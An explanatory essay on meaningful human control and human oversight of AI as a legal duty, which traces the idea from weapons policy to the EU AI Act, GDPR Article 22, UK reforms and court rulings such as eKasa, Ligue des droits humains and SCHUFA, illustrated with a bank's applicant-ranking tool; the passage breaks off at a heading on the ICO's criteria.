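# Meaningful Human Control of AI as a Legal Duty

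## What do "human oversight" and "meaningful human control" mean?

Meaningful human control is the principle that people must be able to understand, influence and answer for what an automated system does, not merely be present while it runs. Campaigners first demanded it for weapons. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers have since applied it to civilian artificial intelligence (AI), including software used in hiring and lending decisions.

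Human oversight is a narrower term. In the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, it means that people supervise a high-risk AI system in use and can override or stop it. High-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, are those in the categories to which the Act attaches its main obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the 2024 Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

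Neither term has a settled meaning. Liu and Xu observe in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues propose a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. The researchers judge its effectiveness by how much it makes harm rarer or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Meaningful oversight is active involvement that improves decisions and is more than a formality, while effective oversight has a tangible good effect on outcomes. The two definitions overlap, and neither specifies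 how much improvement is enough.

### A bank, a ranking tool and a rejected applicant

Suppose a bank buys a tool that ranks job applicants. A recruiter reviews the ranking, and the bank rejects one applicant. The people and organisations in this example have different roles, and most legal duties depend on who has which role.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The trained component that turns input into output | The part of the tool that scores each application |
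| AI system | The product built around a model and put to use | The whole ranking tool, with its screens and settings |
| Provider | Whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name | The company that sells the tool |
| Deployer | The organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes | The bank |
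| Overseer | The individual who has the task of supervising the system while it is in use | The recruiter, if the bank has assigned that task |
| Affected person | Someone whose interests the system's output touches | The rejected applicant |

The entries for provider and deployer condense the definitions in Article 3 of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, the July 2026 amendments did not change those two definitions or that of "AI system". Article 3 does not separately define an AI model, an overseer or an affected person, although the Act applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union".

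The difference between a model and a system matters when several companies contribute to one product. If the company that sells the ranking tool built it on another developer's model, that developer is the provider of the model and the seller is the provider of the system (a "downstream provider" in the Act's vocabulary). The recruiter is the overseer, but the bank is the deployer because the recruiter uses the tool at work under the bank's authority. Whether the bank fulfils its oversight duty therefore depends on what the recruiter knows, has time for and dares to do.

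### Where the idea came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of a dispute over British weapons policy. In March 2013 a UK minister told the House of Lords that weapons systems would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had concluded that it could be "entirely legal" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, without a person authorising the shot, if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war.

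Article 36, a UK organisation that works on legal controls to prevent harm from weapons, seized on the mismatch. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a person always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. A bare promise of human control therefore rules out very little. The organisation called for a positive obligation in international law to keep each individual attack under meaningful human control, with at least these requirements:

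- Information: the operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, why the system has suggested a given target, and what effects the weapon will have.
- Action: a person must start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked governments meeting in Geneva under a UN weapons treaty at what point control over a weapon stops being meaningful. A later briefing by Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

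Many states that had not welcomed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons did welcome the phrase "meaningful human control". *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to several features of the phrase. It left room for some autonomous functions in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let negotiators avoid the old dispute over how to define autonomy.

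This flexibility made the term ambiguous. Article 36 had written of control over individual attacks, but others soon stopped specifying what the control was over. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that speakers might then mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The same ambiguity arises at the bank. Testing the ranking tool once a year gives the bank some control over the tool, but perhaps none over the rejection of a particular applicant.

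The AI Act itself does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The idea reached civilian law without the field that produced it.

### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 the principle had wide support but no detailed theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making process that can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia may see good reason to act and still be unable to, so the process fails to respond to reasons, while brainwashing produces a process that is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of the process through which people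 act, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

They call one condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To make this precise they borrowed a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a military system that checks whether children are near a target, the test has two parts:

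1. If children were not present, the system would not report that they were.
2. If children were present, the system would report it.

Both statements concern what would happen if things were different, so a run of correct answers does not prove them. The paper's example is an image classifier that was very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

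A hiring tool can fail in the same way. Suppose most of the people the bank had hired had no gap in their employment history, and the tool learned to score unbroken histories highly. Its rankings might look sensible for years, but it would still be tracking the wrong property, and it would rank an able applicant who had spent two years caring for a parent near the bottom.

The other condition is *tracing*. What the system does must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible for the crash because they decided to drink before driving.

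The condition is demanding because one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts the responsibility but overestimates the weapon. At the bank, the seller's engineers might know that the tool handles foreign qualifications badly but assume that the bank will allow for this, while the recruiter feels answerable for every rejection but believes the scores are reliable. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp describes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

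Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control of an autonomous weapon without being close to the attack in place or time, provided that the person actually understands the system. Written procedures that make a commander responsible do not create that understanding. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold instead that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

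Their theory does not specify whose reasons a system must track, which could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator, or how reliably it must track them. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. A bank that deliberately sets its tool to screen out older applicants is also in control of the tool, so rules on human control cannot replace rules against discrimination.

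### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators often describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result. A person *in the loop* approves each decision. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene. A person *over the loop* sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its results.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test, which asks whether the system would produce its result if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop if nothing happens without their act, and on the loop if the process continues unless they stop or change it. If the bank's rejections go out only after the recruiter approves them, the recruiter is in the loop. If they go out on Friday unless the recruiter objects, the recruiter is on the loop. In a week when the recruiter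 is too busy to look, the rejections wait in the first case and go out unreviewed in the second.

The bank's head of recruitment, who sets the selection criteria and reviews the hiring figures every quarter, is over the loop. Baum and Laux class both activities as on-the-loop control, the first exercised in advance and the second after the fact. Either can improve later rankings, but a quarterly review comes too late to stop this applicant's rejection.

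Official documents use the terms for human oversight differently, so a reader has to check what they mean in each one. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. An EU expert group's guidelines, published by the European Commission, list "human-in-command" alongside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches.

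No position is best for every task. The Singapore framework notes that a person in the loop would not be feasible in high-speed financial trading. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can set its sensitivity beforehand.

Sources disagree about whether putting a person in the loop is enough for control or oversight. In the Singapore framework, the person in the loop retains "full control" and the AI only advises. Baum and Laux deny that approving each decision makes someone an overseer. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, and they read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring this. They accept that one person can both approve decisions and oversee the system, as the recruiter may. But the recruiter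 is then checking a process that includes their own work, so Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent should also examine the overall pattern of decisions.

### In the loop and in control of nothing

For several reasons, the person who must approve a decision may not be the one who makes it, although the stronger view of the person in the loop assumes that they are the same.

One is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. Experiments have measured it in radiologists, among others. The EDPS points out that if a recruiter accepts a ranking mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS cites a risk-assessment tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to help officers judge whether a suspect would reoffend. Officers had the final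 say on custody or rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This alone is weak evidence of bias, since careful officers would also often agree with a good tool. To settle whether the officers were biased, we would need to know how they acted when the tool was wrong.

A lack of authority has the same effect on someone who sees the problem clearly. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. At the bank, a recruiter might have the formal power to override the ranking and still hesitate, because they would be blamed for a bad override but could blame the tool for a bad ranking.

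The important choice may also be made before the person is involved. Suppose 300 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 20 files at the top of the tool's list. The recruiter may read those 20 carefully and reject some against the tool's advice, but nobody has assessed the other 280 applicants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had this kind of case in mind when they wrote that a person may influence one part of a process but be unable to influence a morally more important part.

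Badly designed human oversight can be worse than openly having none. Gaube and colleagues warn that it creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent. The EDPS advises deployers to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to organise oversight as if the system were acting alone. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

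### From a principle to a legal duty

A legal principle states an aim that people must weigh against other aims, such as speed or cost, while a rule specifies who must do what, so that a judge can establish whether they did it. For example, the principle that people should remain in control of decisions about job applicants could be implemented by a rule that the bank must name an employee who can set aside the ranking before any rejection goes out. The bank could obey that rule by naming an employee who has 30 seconds for each file. This would violate the principle, but the principle does not specify how much time would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out in 2018 that without a detailed theory of meaningful human control, policy-makers could not know which specific regulations to derive from it.

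Deriving them is a task for lawmakers, and "the lawmaker's duty" can mean two things. The first is the duty a legislature itself owes, under a constitution or a human-rights guarantee, to protect people from uncontrolled automated decisions. For the rejected applicant, the question is then whether the state had to pass a law requiring a human check on the ranking. The second is the duty a legislature places on those who build and use AI. The question is then what such a law requires of the bank and of the company that sold it the tool.

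## Must a legislature secure human control of automated decisions?

Several European courts have held that a state may assess people automatically only if a law permits it and contains safeguards. They disagree about whether those safeguards must include a human check. The duty to pass such a law applies only if the state assesses people this way.

### The Slovak cash-register case

The fullest account of the duty comes from a Slovak case about eKasa, a system through which businesses must send every receipt to the tax authority in real time. The authority combined the receipts with other data to calculate which businesses were most likely to break tax rules, and inspectors used the results to decide whom to check. The law on cash registers required businesses to send the receipts but did not mention the scoring. In September 2019 a group of 33 members of parliament challenged parts of that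 law before the Constitutional Court.

The Slovak Constitutional Court's *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021) upheld the challenge on one point and rejected the rest. It struck down a clause that also sent eKasa an identifier for the buyer, if the buyer gave one to the seller. The government had argued that the identifier was voluntary, but Slovakia's data protection office saw no connection between the identifier and the aim of stopping businesses from hiding sales. A University of Antwerp summary overstates the result by reporting that the court found the use of eKasa itself incompatible with the constitution.

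The Slovak Constitutional Court dealt with risk scoring only in its reasons, which Husovec (2021) published in machine translation in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*. It concluded that the scoring had no sufficient basis in law. The judges did not know in detail how the scoring worked, but they thought their conclusion did not depend on those details. The challenged clauses did not mention scoring, so the court had no clause on scoring to strike down.

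### From a fundamental right to a statute

The argument from a fundamental right to a legislature's duty has five steps:

1. The state interferes with a person's rights when it assesses them automatically from their personal data.
2. Only a law can permit that interference, and the law must define its scope.
3. The interference must be proportionate to its purpose.
4. The law must contain safeguards against error and abuse.
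5. Those safeguards must include a person who reviews the results.

The Slovak court accepted the first four steps. It also wanted people to supervise such systems but did not insist that someone review every result.

The court held that automated assessment interferes with a person's right to control information about themselves, even if it has no consequence for them. The state exercises power over people by monitoring and evaluating them, and this makes them feel watched. The court cited a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which treated automatic number-plate checks as an interference even when the check had no adverse result for the driver. By the same reasoning, a Slovak shopkeeper has had their rights limited even if the tax authority scores them as low-risk and no inspector ever visits.

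The software did not itself decide whom to inspect, but this made no difference to the Slovak court. By contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the University of Antwerp summary, this test suits tax audits badly, because several officials may act between a risk score and an audit, and even trivial human steps could then take the audit outside the rule. The court avoided this difficulty by examining the software's assessment rather than the decision that followed it.

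In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of airline passengers' data. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit checks the data against databases and set criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian association challenged the national law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice held that handing such data to a public authority interferes with the rights to privacy and data protection, even if it causes the passenger no inconvenience.

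Under ordinary constitutional law, such an interference needs a basis in statute. The Slovak court extended this rule to software that an authority had introduced as an internal management tool. In Husovec's translation, a "silent law" cannot be the basis for automated assessment. Managers in the tax authority could not introduce it by their own decision, because the question belonged in public debate and the legislative process. The court also gave a practical reason. A score is often an important input for an official who does not correct it critically enough, or at all, so whoever introduces the scoring has already influenced what happens to the people scored.

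General legislation can be enough, even if it doesn't describe the software, as long as it tells people clearly in what circumstances and under what conditions an authority may assess them. The Court of Justice likewise requires a law that permits an interference to define the scope of that interference, but accepts wording open enough to adapt to changing circumstances.

Adding a human decision-maker does not make up for a missing statute. In the Slovak scheme, inspectors chose whom to visit and carried out the visits, but the scoring still lacked a legal basis.

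Proportionality limits what the statute may permit. According to the Slovak court, saving public money does not by itself entitle an authority to automate wherever this is technically possible and useful. A public interest in collecting data also does not prove a public interest in reusing it for another purpose. If a system assesses everyone rather than only suspects, the legislature must consider whether the benefit outweighs the general sense of surveillance. The Court of Justice applied a similar test to flights within the EU. It held that a state may screen passengers on all such flights only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, the state must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.

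### What the safeguards must achieve

The Slovak court held that only the legislature can ensure that the criteria, models and databases behind an assessment are up to date, reliable and non-discriminatory. For this purpose the legislature must provide safeguards of three kinds:

- Transparency: people must be able to learn that a system assesses them, how far the assessment goes and what follows from it. Public registers or individual notices could achieve this. An authority that buys its system from a company cannot rely on the company's trade secrets to withhold the necessary information.
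- Individual protection: people need an effective and accessible way to defend themselves against errors. Depending on the system, this might be an appeal, a correction of the data or access to the logic of the assessment.
- Collective supervision: independent bodies must examine the system before the authority starts to use it and again afterwards, for example through audits, statistics and reviews of sample decisions.

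Collective supervision is necessary because a fault in such a system can affect a large group at once. A shopkeeper can contest their own score, but cannot see whether the system overestimates the risk for every shop of the same kind. The court said that individuals should not have to keep correcting the administration's systematic problems through their own cases. It therefore considered data-protection law, which works mainly through individual rights, insufficient by itself.

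Supervisors must also be able to change what the authority does. If the authority cannot quickly correct errors or explain discriminatory effects, a court or another public body must be able to order corrections and, as a last resort, order the authority to stop using the system in its faulty form.

The court required officials who work with a system to demonstrably know any weak or blind spots it has, because their ignorance can itself be a source of error. Suppose the tax software treats any sharp fall in sales as a sign of hidden income. An inspector who knows this can discount a high score for a beach café whose sales fall in October, and so avoid a pointless investigation. General AI literacy would not be enough, since officials have to know the faults of the particular system they use. "Demonstrably" also implies that the authority must be able to prove that its staff have this knowledge.

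The authority must also record in its impact assessment what people and the software each do at each stage, and it must log how staff use the system. Without these records, an auditor could not tell whether an inspector had questioned a score or simply followed it.

All of this requires human control of the system by auditors, supervisory bodies and informed officials, but it does not require a person to approve each score before it has any effect. The court said there is no single way to protect people from system errors and left the choice of means largely to the legislature.

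### Must a person review each result?

In the passenger-data case, a person must review each positive result, or "hit". Software first compares the booking data with the databases or criteria to find hits. Staff in the passenger information unit then examine each hit by non-automated means. The unit may pass a hit to the police or another competent authority only after this review.

This stage is important because the software is often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of every six people the software had identified were wrong matches. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, considers such a rate nearly certain because the people the system looks for are so rare. Suppose 10 passengers in a million are involved in serious crime, and the software flags nine of them but also flags one in every thousand innocent passengers. It then produces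 nine correct hits and about 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of its hits are wrong even though it has cleared 99.9% of innocent passengers.

The Court of Justice did not leave the reviewers to work out the job for themselves. It held that:

- member states must lay down clear and precise rules to guide the review and keep practice uniform
- each unit must have objective criteria for checking whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates
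- the unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful
- the unit must not pass on a hit if the review finds no basis for reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe that the result is discriminatory
- authorities that receive a hit must take the human review into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the automated result.

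The unit, its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority must also have the staff and equipment their roles require. Passengers need enough understanding of how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not disclose the criteria at the administrative stage. If a case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. These requirements would rule out a review in which an official merely clicks to confirm each hit.

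Thönnes, who had worked for an organisation that brought a similar case, objects that the judgment does not specify the review criteria. This is largely right, since the judgment sets out what the criteria must allow staff to check but not what evidence should persuade them. Thönnes also doubts that any criteria could remedy such a high rate of false hits. The reviewers did reject most of the hits, which partly answers this doubt because it shows that they were not simply deferring to the software. But the figures do not show how many of the rejections were correct, or how many of the remaining hits were also false. Reviewers who see only hits also cannot find the people whom the software missed.

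It is less clear that fundamental rights alone require human review. The EU legislature had already written it into the directive, and the judges interpreted those provisions in the light of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. They did not have to decide whether the directive would have been valid without the provisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), comes closest to an answer by explaining that, given the number of false positives, the system's suitability for its purpose "depends essentially on" the human verification working properly. A law that allowed serious measures against people based on such unreliable hits, with no human check, would therefore probably fail the proportionality test. That conclusion depends on the error rate and the stakes, and might not hold for an accurate system that calculates a minor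 fee.

France's constitutional court had accepted decisions without prior human review four years earlier. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the judges examined a provision that let public authorities take individual decisions solely by algorithm. The senators who challenged it argued that the administration would give up its power to assess each person's situation. The court disagreed, because the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. It upheld the provision, noting three conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

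- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If secrecy rules prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works, it cannot rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which then has to decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm. A court can also review the decision.
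- The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.

Under this arrangement, a human becomes involved only if someone appeals. People who do not realise that a decision is wrong, or have no time to contest it, may never have their case examined by a human. The French court nevertheless found the safeguards appropriate. *France* (Lanna, 2026) reports that the country still has no general legal basis for algorithms in public administration, but regulates them through separate provisions.

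*Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States* (Jančát, 2025) reports that Austria's Constitutional Court has required since the 1980s that the authority legally responsible for a decision can actually exercise decisive influence on the computer-supported process. A purely automated decision is unlawful unless a special law permits it, as is the case for some student grants and tax adjustments. But Austrian courts accept a computer-generated decision if an authorised person approves its dispatch, even though this approval can be a formality.

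The rulings do not establish that the law must require human involvement in every decision. A Slovak scheme lacked a legal basis even though it had human inspectors, while a French provision that allowed decisions without any human involvement at first instance was constitutional. The case for mandatory human review is strongest where a system makes many errors, the consequences are serious and an appeal would come too late. For other uses, the cases support a weaker requirement that people must be able to examine the system, correct it and answer for its results.

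### Systems that revise their own rules

The French and EU courts were closer on self-learning systems. According to the Conseil constitutionnel, an authority must master its algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to them. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This limit appears in the Conseil's reasons, but the operative part upholds the provision without stating a reservation.

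The Court of Justice based its limit on the directive's requirement that the screening criteria be "pre-determined". That requirement excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The court added that such technology could make the individual review redundant. If nobody can understand why a program produced a hit, the reviewer has nothing to check and the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court.

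The French rule applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis of the decision, so an authority can avoid it by involving a person, whereas the EU rule applies even though a person reviews every hit. The Court of Justice's reasoning is more convincing, because a reviewer who cannot discover why the software flagged a passenger is poorly placed to correct its mistakes. Austrian law reaches a related result through the duty to give reasons. Jančát reports that an authority with this duty cannot use the limitations of its computer system to excuse poor reasons.

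Thönnes shows that the EU judgment on surveillance bans only systems that change their criteria without any human intervention and systems too opaque for people to challenge their results. Some commentators had praised it for banning self-learning algorithms altogether. Developers can still combine machine learning with human intervention, and future software might give satisfactory reasons for its results. If a model learns from old cases and then stays fixed while officials test and approve it, it does not change its criteria in use, so the first ban may not apply. The second still would if nobody could explain the model's results.

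### Does the duty extend to private companies?

All three rulings concern the state's own use of automation. The Slovak court based its reasoning on the power relationship between the state and the individual, and the French decision covers administrative decisions. The remaining ruling concerns airline passengers, and although airlines are private companies, public authorities do the screening. The rulings therefore do not show that a legislature must require a human check on a private bank's ranking tool. To argue that, a rejected applicant would also have to show that the state must protect people's rights against automated assessment by private parties, which none of the three decisions establishes.

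EU law also affects how far a national parliament can regulate automated decisions. In Husovec's translation, the Slovak court said that the GDPR lets member states set more specific rules when public authorities process data in the exercise of their powers. It contrasted this with a then-pending EU case about private credit scoring, where the room for national rules was less clear. The contrast concerns the division of powers between the EU and its members, not whether private scoring is harmless.

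The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence addresses private uses more directly. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists chapters on legal remedies and on managing risks and impacts. States that join must also address the risks that private companies create, but they can choose how.

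The declarations listed in the Dutch government's Treaty Database under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* illustrate that choice. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine will instead take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will meet the obligation through its AI Act. Under the EU's approach, the relevant rules for the bank and its applicant are again the Act's own rules on oversight.

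The treaty does not yet bind anyone. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force. The treaty takes effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states.

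A constitutional ruling does not guarantee that a parliament will act. Four years after the eKasa decision, Jančát still described the Slovak legislature as passive on automated decision-making in administrative proceedings. He recommended that it create an explicit legal basis for automated decisions, make a specific authority responsible for each one, and ensure that a human can review it.

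## When does data-protection law count a human's part as meaningful?

Data-protection law treats a decision differently depending on whether a person had a real part in it. Regulators in the EU and the UK do not count someone who merely confirms the software's output. If no one had a real part in the decision, the EU forbids it unless an exception applies, while the UK now mostly allows it if the organisation provides safeguards. Both sets of rules bind private companies as well as public authorities, so they cover a bank that rejects an applicant.

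### What Article 22 of the GDPR forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or to predict things such as how well they will work. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

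An organisation may still take a decision of this kind in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data.

Consent rarely helps an employer, because applicants who want the job can hardly refuse freely, so the contract exception is more useful. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data-protection authorities, discussed an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and might need software to remove the irrelevant ones before it can draw up a shortlist. But the Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so an employer that could use an effective and less intrusive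 method would not meet the test. A bank with 300 applicants would find it harder to argue that its staff could not read them all.

A bank that relies on consent or on the contract exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A reviewer steps in after the software has rejected the applicant, and only if the applicant asks. According to the Working Party, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and must examine all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. If the bank relies on a law instead, that law determines the safeguards.

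### Why "solely" invites a nominal human

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. The bank then does not need to rely on one of the article's exceptions or offer a review by a person under it, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. This gives the bank a reason to put a recruiter between the ranking and the rejection email, even if the recruiter only presses a button. If pressing a button were enough, the bank could use it to deprive rejected applicants of the right under Article 22 to have a person reconsider their case.

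The Working Party tried to close this gap by writing that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture to count. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its data-protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

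These guidelines interpret the law but do not bind the courts, and they leave "competence" largely undefined. A recruiter may be senior and have access to every file, yet not know that the tool misreads foreign qualifications.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a company that supplies a score can itself be making the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The person asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and the lenders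 took the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not cover the agency, and the bank usually could not explain the score because it lacked the information. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies even if the affected person never invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The referring court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that assessment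 to it.

The judgment makes adding a nominal human less useful, because a bank clerk who signs the refusal cannot undo a decision an agency has already made. The Slovak Constitutional Court had likewise examined the tax authority's scoring, not only the inspections that followed.

The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score relies on the score strongly enough, but one that uses it as one factor among many may not. It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to recruitment. If a separate company scores applicants and sells the scores to the bank, the facts resemble those in SCHUFA. If the bank runs the ranking tool itself, it is responsible for both the score and the rejection, so there is less of a gap in legal protection to fill. But an applicant could still argue that the ranking was the real decision if the recruiter almost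 never departed from it.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two changes to Article 22 as part of the wider Digital Omnibus. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force.

The first would replace a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper by the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, makes a similar objection. Taken literally, "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" produce the same result, but the wording could matter in doubtful cases because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

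The other change, to the contract exception, would probably have more practical effect. An organisation could rely on the exception even if a person could have taken the same decision, so the bank could not lose the argument simply because its recruiters could have read 300 applications. It would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has been less willing to change the structure of the article. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop that change. The Council's later compromise of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions. But it keeps the looser reading of "necessary", and adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the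 least intrusive one. This comparison covers only automated methods and does not include a human decision.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not yet done so and that the proposal had drawn more than 1,000 amendments. The current Article 22 therefore still applies.

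### The UK makes "meaningful" the statutory test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into statute a test that EU regulators had set out in guidance.

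The four articles work as follows:

- Article 22A sets the test and defines a significant decision. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
- Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data. The organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or else a substantial public interest together with either a necessary contract or a legal basis. It also stops organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for using personal data.
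- Article 22C requires organisations to inform people about significant automated decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulations which cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). A British bank may now let its tool reject job applicants without a recruiter's involvement, as long as the bank has a lawful basis for using their data, respects the restrictions and provides the safeguards.

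The reform weakens the incentive to invent a human role, since a bank that admits its rejections are automated can usually continue with them. Some incentive remains because the safeguards take time and money. Like the French rules on algorithmic decisions, the reform also puts more of the burden on applicants, because a person has to review a rejection only if the applicant asks.

### The ICO's criteria

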